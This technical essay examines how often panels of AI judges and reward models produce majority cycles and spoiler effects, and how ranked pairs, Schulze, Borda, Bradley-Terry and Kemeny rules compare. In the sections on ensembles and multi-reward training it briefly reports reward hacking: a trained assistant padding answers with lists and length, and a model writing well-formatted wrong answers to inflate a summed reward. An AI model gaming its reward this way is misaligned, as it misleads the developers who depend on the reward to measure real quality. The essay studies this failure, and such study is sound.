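Studies have found that a single AI judge's comparisons contradict each other in anywhere from almost none to more than a fifth of triples, and much of that variation comes from how researchers treat near-ties. There is much less evidence on panels of judges. The closest counts come from benchmarks that use measurements such as accuracy and speed in place of judges, where between 5% and 24% of the sets of competitors have no Condorcet winner.

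### What random rankings would produce

Suppose three judges independently rank three responses at random, with every ranking equally likely. Each judge has six possible rankings, so there are 6 × 6 × 6 = 216 combinations. A cycle arises only if the second and third judges submit the two other rotations of the first judge's ranking, in either order. This happens in 6 × 2 = 12 of the 216 combinations, or 5.6%.

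The chance that a field has no Condorcet winner grows quickly with the number of responses:

| Responses | 3 judges | Very many judges |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.6% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 11.1% | 17.5% |
| 5 | 16.0% | 25.1% |
| 6 | 20.2% | 31.5% |
| 7 | 23.9% | 36.9% |
| 8 | 27.1% | 41.5% |
| 9 | 29.9% | 45.5% |
| 10 | 32.4% | 48.9% |

With five judges and eight responses, the chance is 33.4%. The last column shows the limit as the number of judges grows. *Condorcet Winner Probabilities*, by Krishnamoorthy and Raghavachari, reviews the formulas for this limit and proves that each additional response makes a Condorcet winner less likely.

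Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, shows that some patterns of rankings lack a Condorcet winner more often than random rankings, which some voting theorists have treated as the worst case. In one such pattern, eight responses are arranged in a circle, and each judge picks a starting point at random and ranks the responses in order around the circle. With three such judges, there is no Condorcet winner 65.6% of the time, compared with 27.1% for random rankings. Sauermann proves that 65.6% is the highest rate possible when judges draw their rankings independently from the same distribution.

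The circle produces so many cycles because its underlying preferences already form one, with most judges preferring each response to the next one around. Tsetlin et al. prove that for three candidates and a very large electorate, random rankings produce the most cycles unless the underlying distribution of preferences already contains a majority cycle like this. The figures for random rankings are therefore a reasonable ceiling for judges who share a standard and differ through noise, but not for judges who apply conflicting standards.

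### Why agreement lowers the rate and close responses raise it

Real judges usually agree more than random ones. Suppose each of three judges reports a shared ranking of three responses with probability q and otherwise picks a ranking at random. If two judges report the shared ranking, they form a majority in every comparison, so there is no cycle. The chance of a cycle is (1 − q)²(1 + 2q)/18. It falls from 5.6% when q is 0 to 2.8% when q is 0.5 and 0.6% when q is 0.8.

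Simulations of elections show a similar effect. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (2015) cites work by Brandt and Seedig, who used a spatial model of voters' preferences that is common in political science. With 15 voters, a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time for three candidates and 59% of the time for 50. When 15 voters rank three candidates at random, a Condorcet winner exists about 92% of the time.

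Agreement can also come from shared mistakes, so an absence of cycles doesn't show that a panel ranks well. When all nine models in Kohli's panel gave the same answer, that answer was correct 90.9% of the time. Nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would have been right in 99.99% of such cases.

Cycles are more likely when responses have similar scores. Suppose a single judge makes each comparison independently, and its choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, the standard formula for training reward models. If three responses have equal scores, each comparison is a coin flip. Two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles, so the chance of a cycle is 25%. The chance falls to 12.7% if each score is one point above the next, and to 0.4% if the gaps are three points.

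A panel's rate of cycles similarly moves toward the rate for random rankings when the responses differ little in quality, because noise and individual taste then decide how each judge ranks them. Best-of-n responses may often be this close in quality, because they usually come from the same model and answer the same prompt.

### Cycles within a single judge's verdicts

*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) tested two judges on AlpacaEval, a benchmark that compares models' responses to the same instructions. For each instruction, the researchers checked whether a judge's three comparisons within a group of three models contradicted one another. The judge saw each pair of responses four times, twice in each order, and the researchers averaged its probability of preferring each response.

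With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, 4.0% of instructions produced a contradiction when the three models differed clearly in strength, and 8.5% did when all three were close. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the rate was between 21% and 23% regardless of how much the models differed. This is not far below the 25% that coin flips would produce, and Xu and colleagues suspect that GPT-3.5-Turbo could not tell the responses apart. Both judges are now several generations old.

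Averaging over all the instructions removed the cycles. Among 20 models, no three formed a cycle in GPT-4-Turbo's average preferences. A few cycles appeared when the researchers showed each pair in a single random order instead. So a leaderboard can be free of cycles even when many of the individual verdicts behind it contradict one another. Best-of-n can't average over instructions in this way, because it must choose a winner for one prompt at a time.

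Gupta and Kumar (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability*, looked at individual inputs. They took 30 documents, each with summaries by eight systems, and had four models compare every pair of summaries three times. Eight summaries form 56 triples. On the question of which summary was more coherent, the results were:

| Judge | Cyclic triples | Documents with at least one cycle | Cyclic triples in the worst document |
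|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.8% | 33.3% | 3.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.4% | 46.7% | 7.1% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 2.2% | 50.0% | 14.3% |
| Mistral-Small-3.1 | 4.1% | 50.0% | 30.4% |

A low rate of cycles per triple can thus go with a high rate per document. When 4.1% of triples are cyclic, the average document has more than two cyclic triples. The cycles were also spread very unevenly across documents. In Mistral-Small's worst document, 17 of the 56 triples were cyclic, close to the maximum of 20 for eight items, so its coefficient of consistency, the measure from Pokharel and colleagues, was only 0.15.

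The share of documents with a cycle reached 66.7% when Llama judged fluency. Gupta and Kumar note that the summaries were all similarly fluent, which fits the idea that responses of similar quality cause cycles. Position bias, a judge's tendency to favor a response for its place in the prompt, may also have contributed, because three queries cannot be split evenly between the two orders.

### Position bias and ties

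Position bias alone can produce a cycle. Suppose a judge compares three equally good responses, a, b and c, in pairs and always picks the one shown first. If the system presents the pairs as a and b, b and c, and c and a, the judge picks a over b, b over c and c over a. Showing each pair in both orders exposes the bias, because the judge's verdict flips. Many researchers then record a tie.

In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) count two patterns involving ties as contradictions, along with strict cycles. In one, the judge prefers x to y and y to z but calls x and z equal. In the other, it calls x equal to y and y equal to z but prefers x to z. They used questions from MT-Bench and ArenaHard and measured the share of sets of four or five responses that contained any of the three patterns.

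With Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, the share was 15.22%. It fell to 4.40% with a method that added up the judge's probabilities for each verdict across both orders and picked the most likely one, or with a related method to break ties. Most of the contradictions had come from ties. The 15.22% can't be compared with a rate per triple, because a set of four responses contains four triples and a set of five contains ten.

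Huang, Sun and Yang (2026), in *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs*, also include ties when they count cycles. They represent a tie as a preference in both directions and exclude only loops made entirely of ties. A loop of one strict preference and two ties therefore counts as a cycle, although it would not be one under any majority rule.

*Pair Difficulty Matters* (Brocai and Becker, 2026) reports the patterns separately. Six judges, two each from the GPT-5.4, Ministral-3 and Gemma-3 families, compared 200 excerpts from school texts for readability and 200 student essays for quality. Each judge saw every pair it compared in both orders, and a flipped verdict counted as a tie. Strict cycles made up 0.0% of triples for all six judges in both collections. The pattern of two preferences and a tie made up at most 4.9% of triples, and the pattern of two ties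 and a preference made up 3.6% to 29.3%.

A judge can sensibly tie x with y and y with z but prefer x to z, because it may detect only the larger difference between x and z. The verdicts that flipped when the order was reversed were concentrated in close pairs. On school texts, GPT-5.4-mini gave the same verdict in both orders for 66% of the quarter of pairs with the closest human ratings and 96% of the quarter with ratings furthest apart.

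Much of the difference between Brocai and Becker's 0.0% and Xu and colleagues' 4% to 23% probably comes from how they handled close pairs. Xu and colleagues averaged probabilities, so a judge that favored x with a probability of 51% still counted as preferring x. Brocai and Becker counted a preference only if the judge chose the same text in both orders. A judge that flipped a fair coin for every verdict would choose x over y in both orders a quarter of the time, so the chance of a strict cycle among three texts would be 2 × (1/4)³, or 3.1%. If every pair had to yield a preference, the chance would be 25%.

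Recording ties, however, leaves some sets of responses without a Condorcet winner, and it can also produce a strict majority cycle when several judges' verdicts are combined. Suppose one judge prefers a to b, another prefers b to c and a third prefers c to a, and each calls the other two pairs ties. No judge's verdicts contain a cycle, but in the combined vote a beats b, b beats c and c beats a, each by a margin of 1.

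### Benchmark measurements as judges

Gordienko and colleagues provide the most detailed evidence on cycles between evaluators, but their evaluators are measurements, not AI judges. They use HELM MMLU, a set of language model results on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects.

The cycles found in 51 of the 57 subjects come from a very broad search. It used six measurements: accuracy, running time, output length in bytes, output length in tokens, and two based on the probabilities that the models assigned to text. Six measurements form 20 groups of three, and the 22 models with full results form 1,540, so each subject offered up to 30,800 chances to find a cycle. If the rankings were random, about 1,700 of these would produce cycles, so finding at least one in most subjects is unsurprising.

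They also tested how adding a model affects a ranking based on average rank, which is equivalent to the Borda count. For each subject, they took the 15 most accurate models with complete results and ranked them by their average position on accuracy, speed and brevity. Adding one more model made at least two of the original 15 swap places in 44 of the 57 subjects.

In world history, for example, the top five models were originally two versions of GPT-4, Claude-3-Opus, Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, in that order. After Llama-2 was added, Claude-3-Opus fell from third to fifth, behind Qwen1.5 and GPT-3.5, even though Llama-2 was less accurate than all 15 models already ranked. Llama-2 was faster than Claude-3-Opus but slower than GPT-3.5, so adding it lowered Claude-3-Opus by one place in the speed ranking and left GPT-3.5 where it was.

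The same version of GPT-4 stayed first, so Llama-2 was not a spoiler. Fifteen models form 105 pairs, and a subject counts among the 44 if any pair swaps order, so the figure is weak evidence of how often the winner changes. It also doesn't apply to ranked pairs or the Schulze method, because it comes from the Borda count, which is not a Condorcet method.

Cycles were much less common when the researchers examined whole sets of models instead of searching for one bad example. They combined 83 sets of 3 to 9 models with 42 sets of measurements across all 57 subjects, which gave 198,702 combinations. Majorities produced a consistent ranking in 93.7% of them, compared with the 66.6% that random rankings of the same sizes would give.

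Much of that consistency comes from measurements that are nearly copies of one another. Four of the six in this test are versions of accuracy that differ only in how strictly they match an answer to the key. The share of fields with a consistent majority ranking depends heavily on the mix:

| Measurements | Consistent majority ranking | Single-peaked rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Three accuracy | 100.0% | 99.98% |
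| Two accuracy, one efficiency | 99.9% | 82.4% |
| One accuracy, two efficiency | 80.8% | 39.8% |

Overall, 69% of individual fields were single-peaked, about twice the 35% expected from random rankings. The share dropped quickly as the number of models grew. With three measurements, it was 92.6% for three models, 58.8% for five and 22.6% for nine. The figure for nine is still above chance, since random rankings of nine models would almost never be single-peaked.

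The share of combinations that were single-peaked in every subject also depended on how ties between equal scores were broken. Breaking them alphabetically gave 41%, while breaking them at random gave about 30%. An operator who relies on single-peaked rankings to rule out cycles should therefore check whether the rankings stay single-peaked under another tie-breaking method.

### Why most cycles leave the winner alone

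Cycles are much more common than missing Condorcet winners, even when rankings are random. When three judges rank nine responses at random, a cycle appears somewhere among the responses 86% of the time, but a Condorcet winner is missing only 30% of the time.

This is because a cycle removes the Condorcet winner only when it is at the top of the order. Suppose eight responses have no ties and exactly one cyclic triple. Each of the other five responses either beats all three in the cycle or loses to all three, so the three must occupy adjacent places in the order. The cycle could be in any of six places, from positions 1 to 3 down to positions 6 to 8. If all six were equally likely, five cycles out of six would leave a Condorcet winner. The real share could be lower if the best responses are also the closest in quality.

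The number of cycles becomes even less informative as the number of responses grows. Pokharel and colleagues had models compare people seeking housing or emergency care, and found that the coefficient of consistency settled near a fixed value as the number of people grew, so the share of cyclic triples stayed roughly constant. If 1% of triples are cyclic, eight responses contain about 0.6 cyclic triples on average, and 30 responses contain about 41.

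Gordienko and colleagues also report how often one candidate beat all the others. For this test they used three measurements on each of three benchmarks. On HELM MMLU, these were accuracy, speed and brevity. The other two benchmarks compare classifiers, which are programs that sort data into categories. On PMLB, the measurements were accuracy and two kinds of robustness to errors in the data. On OpenML, they were accuracy, training time and running time. The last column gives the rate expected if the measurements had ranked the same numbers of candidates at random:

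| Benchmark | Candidates | Fields with a cycle | No Condorcet winner | Random rankings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELM MMLU | 3 to 9 language models | 906 of 4,731 (19%) | 766 (16%) | 11% |
| PMLB | 6 classifiers | 12 of 63 (19%) | 3 (5%) | 20% |
| OpenML | 7 classifiers | 40 of 80 (50%) | 19 (24%) | 24% |

On PMLB and OpenML, at least half of the sets of models with a cycle still had a Condorcet winner. On HELM MMLU, only about 15% did, partly because most of its sets had three or four models, which left little room for a cycle that excluded the top model.

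Related measurements left no Condorcet winner far less often than random rankings would, while conflicting measurements did so at least as often as random rankings, as Sauermann's circle suggests they can. AI judges with the same instructions are probably more like the PMLB measurements. A panel in which one judge scores accuracy, another brevity and a third style may be closer to the other two benchmarks.

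In 18 of the 19 OpenML fields without a Condorcet winner, the Smith set excluded at least one of the seven classifiers. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method would have picked the same winner with or without the excluded classifiers.

Even when the original results contain no cycle, rerunning an evaluation with a new sample of questions may change the winner without any candidate being added or removed. Gordienko and colleagues took the 3,825 HELM MMLU fields with a consistent ranking and repeatedly drew new samples from the test questions. On average, the original winner still beat every other model in 87.1% of samples.

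### What nobody has counted

No one appears to have published how often panels of language-model judges or reward models lack a Condorcet winner, or how large their Smith sets are, although an application to financial texts found no cycles. The closest comparison may be Delemazure's study of groups of five people who each ranked four AI-written statements. In 5% of the groups, removing a losing statement changed the ranked pairs result, which can happen only when there is no Condorcet winner. If five judges ranked four statements at random, there would be no Condorcet winner 13.9% of the time. Human panels therefore seem to lack a Condorcet winner less often than random rankings would on this kind of text, but AI panels may behave differently.

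The measurement would be simple to carry out:

1. Generate a fixed set of responses to each prompt. Have every judge compare every pair in both orders, and save the verdicts.
2. Compute the margins and count the prompts that have no Condorcet winner. Report separately the cases that come from a tie and those that come from a cycle among the leading responses.
3. Record the size of the Smith set, and test which removals of losing responses, one or several at a time, change the winner under ranked pairs and the Schulze method.

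The results should cover different levels of agreement between judges and different gaps in quality between responses, since both affect how often cycles occur. Saved verdicts on eight responses can be reused for every smaller set of them, so one experiment can show how the rate changes between three and eight responses.

If about 5% of prompts lack a Condorcet winner, estimating that share to within one percentage point takes around 1,800 prompts. With five judges and eight responses, each prompt takes 28 × 2 × 5 = 280 comparisons, or about 504,000 in total. Reward models require far fewer runs because each model scores each response only once. Five reward models would need 72,000 scores, and a developer that already stores such scores for best-of-n could compute the rate without running any model again.

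## Would averaging scores or fitting ratings avoid spoilers?

Averaging rules out spoilers if every judge scores each response on a fixed scale, without regard to the other responses. In practice, judges use different scales, and a common remedy, rescaling the scores within each set of responses, makes spoilers possible again. Methods that fit ratings to pairwise results, such as the Bradley-Terry model, can have spoilers even when there is a Condorcet winner. Statistically, this may not be a fault, because comparisons with a losing response can be evidence about the others.

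### Why fixed scores leave no spoilers

A response's average depends only on its own scores. If the operator removes a losing response, the other averages stay the same, so the same response wins. An added response can change the result only by having the highest average, which makes it the winner, not a spoiler. The same is true of the median, the lowest score and any other formula that uses only the response's own scores.

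This doesn't contradict Arrow's theorem, which applies to rules that use only the judges' rankings. Scores also record how far apart two responses are, so one judge's strong preference can outweigh two weak ones.

The guarantee fails if a judge's scores depend on which other responses are being compared. Reward models usually score each response separately, which avoids this problem. A language model that sees all the responses together might give a mediocre one a higher score when the rest are poor.

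### What happens when judges use different scales

Suppose three reward models give these scores:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 6 | 0.6 | 20 |
| b | 5 | 0.5 | 60 |
| c | 1 | 0.1 | 40 |

The plain averages are 8.9 for a, 21.8 for b and 13.7 for c. They follow Model 3's order because its scores are so much larger than the other models' scores. Response c ranks above a, although the other two models put c far below a. The scores therefore need some rescaling before they are averaged.

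One option is to standardize each model's scores within the field, by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. Some training methods do something similar when they compute group-relative rewards. Here it gives:

| Response | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.93 | 0.93 | −1.22 | 0.21 |
| b | 0.46 | 0.46 | 1.22 | 0.72 |
| c | −1.39 | −1.39 | 0.00 | −0.93 |

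Response b wins. But if we remove c, each model has two scores left, and standardizing two different scores always turns them into 1 and −1. Response a then averages 0.33 and b averages −0.33, so a wins. The losing response c was a spoiler because its low scores from Models 1 and 2 widened the spread of those models' scores, which shrank the standardized gap between a and b.

Two of the three models prefer a to b, and two prefer a to c, so a is the Condorcet winner. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect a with or without c. Standardizing within the field can therefore create a spoiler where neither method has one.

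It is better to choose the conversion in advance. Afrin and Shihab estimate each judge's mean and spread on a separate set of data and then apply the same conversion everywhere. Suppose such data gave spreads of 1, 0.1 and 10 for the three models. Dividing each model's scores by its spread gives averages of 4.7 for a, 5.3 for b and 2.0 for c, so b wins whether or not c is present.

This removes the spoiler, but the result depends on the calibration and the formula. If Model 3's spread had been more than 20 instead of 10, a would have won. With the spreads we assumed, the mean and the minimum favor b, while the median favors a.

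In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) explain a further problem with using the minimum or the median. Bradley-Terry training determines only the differences between scores, so a reward model fits the data equally well with any constant added to all its scores for a prompt. The constant doesn't affect the ranking by mean, because it changes every response's average by the same amount, but it can change which model gives a response its lowest or middle score. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty during training that pulls the sum of the two scores in each comparison toward zero.

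Pairwise voting needs none of this, because it uses only each judge's ranking of the responses. It also limits the influence of any one judge. A response that exploits a flaw in one reward model to get an enormous score may have the highest average, but it gains only one vote from that model in each comparison.

A large gap in scores is also easy to misread as a strong preference. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of four points means that about 98% of labelers would prefer the higher-scoring response, but they might all prefer it only slightly.

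In *Approximating Human Preferences Using a Multi-Judge Learned System*, Sprejer, Avalos and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of drift in judges' scales by distorting ten judges' scores in ways that preserved their order, for example by making the judges too generous. The plain average then explained up to 40% less of the variation in the preference scores they were trying to predict. This overstates the harm for best-of-n, since shifting every response's score equally doesn't change which one wins. Still, pairwise margins would not change at all, because the distortions preserve each judge's order.

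### What averaging reward models has achieved

Researchers have mostly judged ensembles of reward models by whether they pick better responses and resist reward hacking, not by whether they have spoilers. *UMM-RM* (2025) says earlier work compared three ways to combine an ensemble's scores, which were taking the mean, taking the worst-case score, and using a score that accounts for the models' uncertainty. It adds that ensembles often take more computation to train or run.

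In an early test, Eisenstein and colleagues built ensembles of five reward models and used them to choose the best of several summaries. A larger reward model rated the chosen summary above the original system's output 90% of the time when the ensemble averaged models with separate pretraining, compared with 87.3% when the five shared their pretraining and an average of 85.3% for single models. Taking the minimum score generally did worse than the alternatives.

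The ensembles did not stop reward hacking. When the researchers trained an assistant against one, about half of its answers became lists, compared with about 8% in the human preference data. Summaries doubled in length. All the reward models scored these features too highly, so averaging could not correct the mistake.

Afrin and Shihab recently found similar results. They had a small language model write 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges chose among them. Selecting by the judges' mean score gave a correct answer for 10.0% of the problems. Using the minimum score gave 10.8%, as did an average that penalized disagreement, and the best single judge reached 7.5%. A perfect judge would have reached about 37%. The sample was too small to show whether any of these methods differed from the mean, although panels of five beat single judges by 2.8 percentage points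 on average across all the judges.

So there is little evidence that one formula for combining scores selects better responses than another, and an operator can reasonably choose one based on other properties, such as resistance to spoilers. These experiments didn't include ranked pairs or the Schulze method, so we can't tell from them whether switching to pairwise voting would reduce accuracy.

A formula learned from data can also be free of spoilers. Sprejer and colleagues trained a small neural network to turn a response's ten scores into one number. It explained 58% of the variation in the preference scores, compared with 50% for the mean and 35% for the best single judge. Its only inputs are the response's own scores, so once training ends, adding other responses can't affect its output.

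There is also a theoretical case for averaging. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues, 2026) proves that when a language model is trained on the average of n reward models, its quality approaches what a perfect reward would produce. The gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so using four times as many reward models halves it. The proof assumes that the reward models' errors are independent and average out to zero, but the lists and long summaries in the earlier experiments came from errors that did not average out.

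### How Borda counts and Bradley-Terry ratings are related

When the judges supply only comparisons, an operator can still calculate a score for each response. The Borda count scores a response by adding up how often judges prefer it to the others. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers also use to train reward models, instead gives each response a strength, chosen to best fit the observed results. The larger the gap in strength between two responses, the more likely the stronger one is to win.

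This approach works even when judges have compared only some of the pairs, because if x usually beats z and z usually beats y, the model predicts that x would usually beat y. If the true probabilities follow the formula exactly, the gap between two responses' strengths does not depend on which other responses are present, so with enough data there would be no spoilers.

When real preferences don't follow the formula, the result is close to a Borda count, as in Procaccia and colleagues' example with duplicates. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) makes this precise with a theorem. It assumes that we know how often people prefer each response to each other one, that each response can receive any score, and that both responses in a comparison come from the same distribution. A response's Borda score is the probability that a random person prefers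 it to a response drawn from that distribution. Under these assumptions, Bradley-Terry training ranks the responses in exactly the order of their Borda scores.

To prove this, start with the best fit. There, the formula's average win probability for each response must equal its actual Borda score, since otherwise raising or lowering the response's strength would improve the fit. This average rises with strength in the same way for every response, so a response with a higher Borda score must have a higher strength. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying equation to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, who studied it long before reward models existed.

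Adding responses to the data changes the distribution from which a response is drawn at random. This changes every response's Borda score, which is how spoilers arise.

### A spoiler despite a Condorcet winner

Suppose five judges rank three responses:

| Number of judges | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |

Response a beats both b and c by 3 judges to 2, so it is the Condorcet winner. But the Borda count gives 6 points to a, 7 to b and 2 to c, so b wins. Without c, response a wins by 3 points to 2. Including c reverses the order of a and b, even though every judge ranks c below b and a majority ranks it below a.

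The Bradley-Terry model gives the same result. Fitted only to the comparisons between a and b, it ranks a first, with a 60% chance of beating b. When we add all the comparisons with c, it ranks b first and lowers a's chance of beating b to 42%, even though the judges' comparisons between a and b have not changed. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method elect a both times. The changes of order that Gordienko and colleagues found on HELM MMLU have the same cause.

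One argument for electing b is that no judge ranks it last, while two of the five rank a last. Halpern and colleagues explain that Borda favors broadly acceptable compromises over responses that a narrow majority prefers. Critics answer that this rewards bland responses. For someone worried about spoilers, the more serious objection is that b wins only because of a response that no judge considers better than b.

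A developer can avoid this failure by replacing the individual verdicts on each pair with the majority's verdict before fitting the model. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers do this, and it produces the same order as the Copeland rule, which counts head-to-head victories. Response a then wins with or without c. But Copeland ignores the size of the margins and often produces ties. In the nine-judge example, each response has one victory, so all three tie.

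If a leaderboard refits its ratings whenever a new model enters, each new model can be a spoiler. A reward model's scores are fixed once training ends, so the other responses in a best-of-n field don't affect them. But the choice of responses in its training data may already have affected which of two answers it scores higher.

The theorem also assumes that each response's score can be set independently, which real reward models can't do because the same parameters produce every score. According to Halpern and colleagues, Ge and colleagues showed that a model that calculates scores as a weighted sum of fixed features can rank one response above another even when every labeler prefers the second. The Borda count never does this.

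### Treating cycles as errors

The statistical case against worrying about spoilers assumes that there is one true ranking, that each judge reports it with some errors, and that the task is to find the ranking that best explains the reports. A cycle among the majorities is then a sign that some of them are wrong. In *Designing Rules to Pick a Rule*, Berker, Armstrong and colleagues contrast this approach with choosing a rule for its formal properties, such as independence of clones.

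Kemeny's rule, named after the mathematician John Kemeny, fits this view well. It considers every possible ranking and counts its disagreements with the judges, adding one each time a judge orders a pair the other way. The ranking with the fewest disagreements wins. For the nine-judge example, the counts are:

| Ranking | Disagreements |
|---|---|
| c, b, a | 10 |
| a, c, b | 12 |
| c, a, b | 13 |
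| b, a, c | 14 |
| b, c, a | 15 |
| a, b, c | 17 |

Kemeny's rule therefore chooses c, b, a, as ranked pairs and the Schulze method do.

This is also the most likely true ranking under the Mallows model, in which each pair that a judge puts in the wrong order multiplies the probability of that judge's ranking by the same number φ, between 0 and 1. If the judges err independently, the probability of all their rankings together is proportional to φ raised to the total number of disagreements. Since φ is less than 1, the ranking with the fewest disagreements makes the judges' rankings most likely.

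The most likely ranking can still be quite uncertain. In the nine-judge example, the best-fitting value of φ is about 0.65. At that value, if all six rankings were equally plausible beforehand, the ranking c, b, a would have a 49% chance of being correct, and c would have a 62% chance of being the best response.

Response b is a spoiler under Kemeny's rule too, because a wins when b is removed. A statistician can accept this because, if there is a true order, the judges' strong preferences for c over b and for b over a are evidence that c is better than a. Removing b discards that evidence, so the winner can reasonably change.

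Kemeny's rule shares some of the guarantees of ranked pairs, but clones can change its winner. It always elects a Condorcet winner, and responses outside the Smith set don't affect its choice, because the ranking with the fewest disagreements puts every member of the set above every outsider.

Suppose we add three copies of c to the nine-judge example, and every judge ranks them immediately below c. Ranking c and its copies above a now overrides four majorities of 1, while ranking a first overrides only the majority of 3 for b over a, so Kemeny's rule elects a. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method still elect c. Kemeny's result changes because the Mallows model treats the narrow preference for a over c as four independent pieces of evidence, one for c and one for each copy.

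### When are AI judges noisy readings of one truth?

The statistical view suits questions with a right answer, such as whether a proof is valid, when all the judges have the same instructions. Even then, the judges may not err independently. In Kohli's tests of nine models, all nine gave the wrong answer on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced less than one. Methods that weighted judges by accuracy or estimated their error rates closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and nine independent judges.

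*Who can we trust?* (Qian, Sun and colleagues, 2026) extended the Bradley-Terry model to judges of unequal reliability. The extended model divides the gap between two responses' strengths by a number for each judge, which is larger for judges whose verdicts follow the common ranking less closely. It estimates these numbers from the comparisons alone. Judges with more cycles in their own verdicts received much less weight.

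Eight language models compared summaries of news articles, and the researchers scored how well the combined rankings matched human ratings, with 1 being a perfect match. Averaging each summary's win probabilities scored 0.45, the ordinary Bradley-Terry model 0.49, and the new version 0.51. Every pair was in the data, so the theorem implies that the first two methods should produce the same order from the same probabilities. Their scores probably differ because the researchers corrected for position bias before fitting the model. The best single judge scored 0.50 with the ordinary model, so combining all eight improved the score by at most 0.01.

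Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish a consistent but biased majority from a correct minority. Similarly, Afrin and Shihab prove that judges' scores alone can't reveal an error that all the judges share. Only known correct answers or human checks can overcome these limits.

The statistical view fits poorly when judges apply different standards, because there may be no true ranking for them to misreport. Sprejer and colleagues tried to predict the preferences of a language model playing 14 characters, including a child, a professor and a chief executive. Their more interpretable formula explained 57.5% of the variation when each example used the rating of one randomly chosen character, and 69.5% when it used the average of all 14 ratings. Part of what had looked like error in the first case was disagreement between the characters.

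Running each judge several times can help an operator find out why the judges disagree. If a judge's verdicts change from run to run, much of the disagreement is noise, and averaging repeated runs will reduce it. If each judge's verdicts are stable but the judges still disagree, the cause is either different criteria or a lasting bias, and more runs won't help.

When the criteria differ, the operator also has to decide how to trade them off, and neither averaging nor voting settles that. In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to solve mathematics problems using the sum of three rewards: one each for a correct answer, the right format and suitable length. Over five training steps, the total rose from 1.445 to 1.973 as the model learned to write short, correctly formatted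 answers that were wrong, and the reward for correct answers fell from 0.258 to 0.090.

Pairwise voting would have led to the same mistake. If each of the three criteria had one vote, a wrong answer with the right format and length would beat a correct answer that had neither, by 2 to 1. Yuan and colleagues instead gave more weight to whichever rewards were lagging. One model then averaged 60.7% accuracy on three sets of test problems, compared with 37.5% under fixed weights and 55.9% before training, but it followed the format less often than under fixed weights. If correctness is essential, an operator can also discard wrong answers first and rank the rest by the other criteria.

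## What changes when the whole ranking is used to train a model?

Best-of-n keeps only one response, so the order of the others doesn't matter. Training often uses the whole ranking, making the model more likely to produce responses near the top and less likely to produce those near the bottom. Having a Condorcet winner is then not enough to prevent spoilers, because if there is a cycle anywhere among the responses, adding or removing one response can change the order of two others. Ranked pairs still guarantees that removing the first or last response leaves the others in the same order, but the Schulze method does not.

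### One cycle anywhere is enough

If no pair is tied and the majority preferences contain no cycle, they form a single ranking, and both methods return it. Removing a response doesn't change the margins among the others, so they keep their order.

If there is a cycle, no ranking can agree with every preference in it, so the rule must rank some response y above some response x even though a majority prefers x to y. As in the earlier argument about winners, deleting the other responses one at a time eventually leaves only x and y, with x ranked first, so one of the deletions must reverse them. This happens wherever the cycle is, even below a Condorcet winner.

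For example, suppose we add a response d to the nine-judge example and every judge ranks it first. Ranked pairs and the Schulze method both give the ranking d, c, b, a. Without b, both give d, a, c. Response d wins either way, so best-of-n is unaffected, but a model trained on these rankings would learn to prefer c to a when b is included and a to c when it is not.

This stricter condition fails far more often, since cycles are much more common than missing Condorcet winners.

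### Removing the first or last response

With ranked pairs, removing either the first or the last response leaves the others in the same order, as long as the tie-breaking order is fixed. This is because no accepted chain between two of the others passes through the removed response, as shown earlier for the last response. It also holds for the first, because no accepted preference puts anything above it, so no accepted chain can lead into it.

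An operator can repeat this step as often as needed. If ranked pairs orders eight responses, applying it to only those in places three to five gives the same order for those three. Voting theorists call this property local independence of irrelevant alternatives. It does not guarantee that the remaining responses keep their order when one is removed from the middle, as b is in the example above.

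The 21-judge example shows that the Schulze method lacks this property. The method ranks the four responses in the order s, p, r, q. Removing q, the last-place response, changes the order to p, r, s, so s falls from first place to last.

Removing the first response can disrupt the order of the others just as much. Suppose all 21 judges reverse their rankings. Every majority preference then changes direction but keeps its margin, so every path runs backwards with the same strength and the Schulze ranking becomes q, r, p, s. If we remove q, s moves from last of four to first of three, and the ranking becomes s, r, p. Ranked pairs gives q, s, r, p before the removal and s, r, p after it.

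Schulze answers a critic, Munger, who argued that if a ranking reflects merit, the runner-up should win when the winner is removed. Munger also claimed that under the Schulze method the runner-up could instead drop to last place. Schulze defines the runner-up as a response ranked below only the winner, and proves that it cannot drop to last. It can still fail to win, as r does here.

To see why, suppose no pairs are tied. Let w be the winner and b the runner-up. If no response other than w beats b, nothing can rank above b once w is removed. Otherwise, let z be the response other than w that beats b by the largest margin, M. Since z did not rank above b, there was a path from b to z with a strength of at least M.

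- If the path avoids w, it survives the removal. Without w, no path to b is stronger than M, so z still does not rank above b.
- If the path goes through w, let y be the response just before w. It cannot be b, because w's path to b is stronger than M and so must be a direct victory. The part of the path from b to y survives, so y does not rank above b.

Either way, at least one response does not rank above b.

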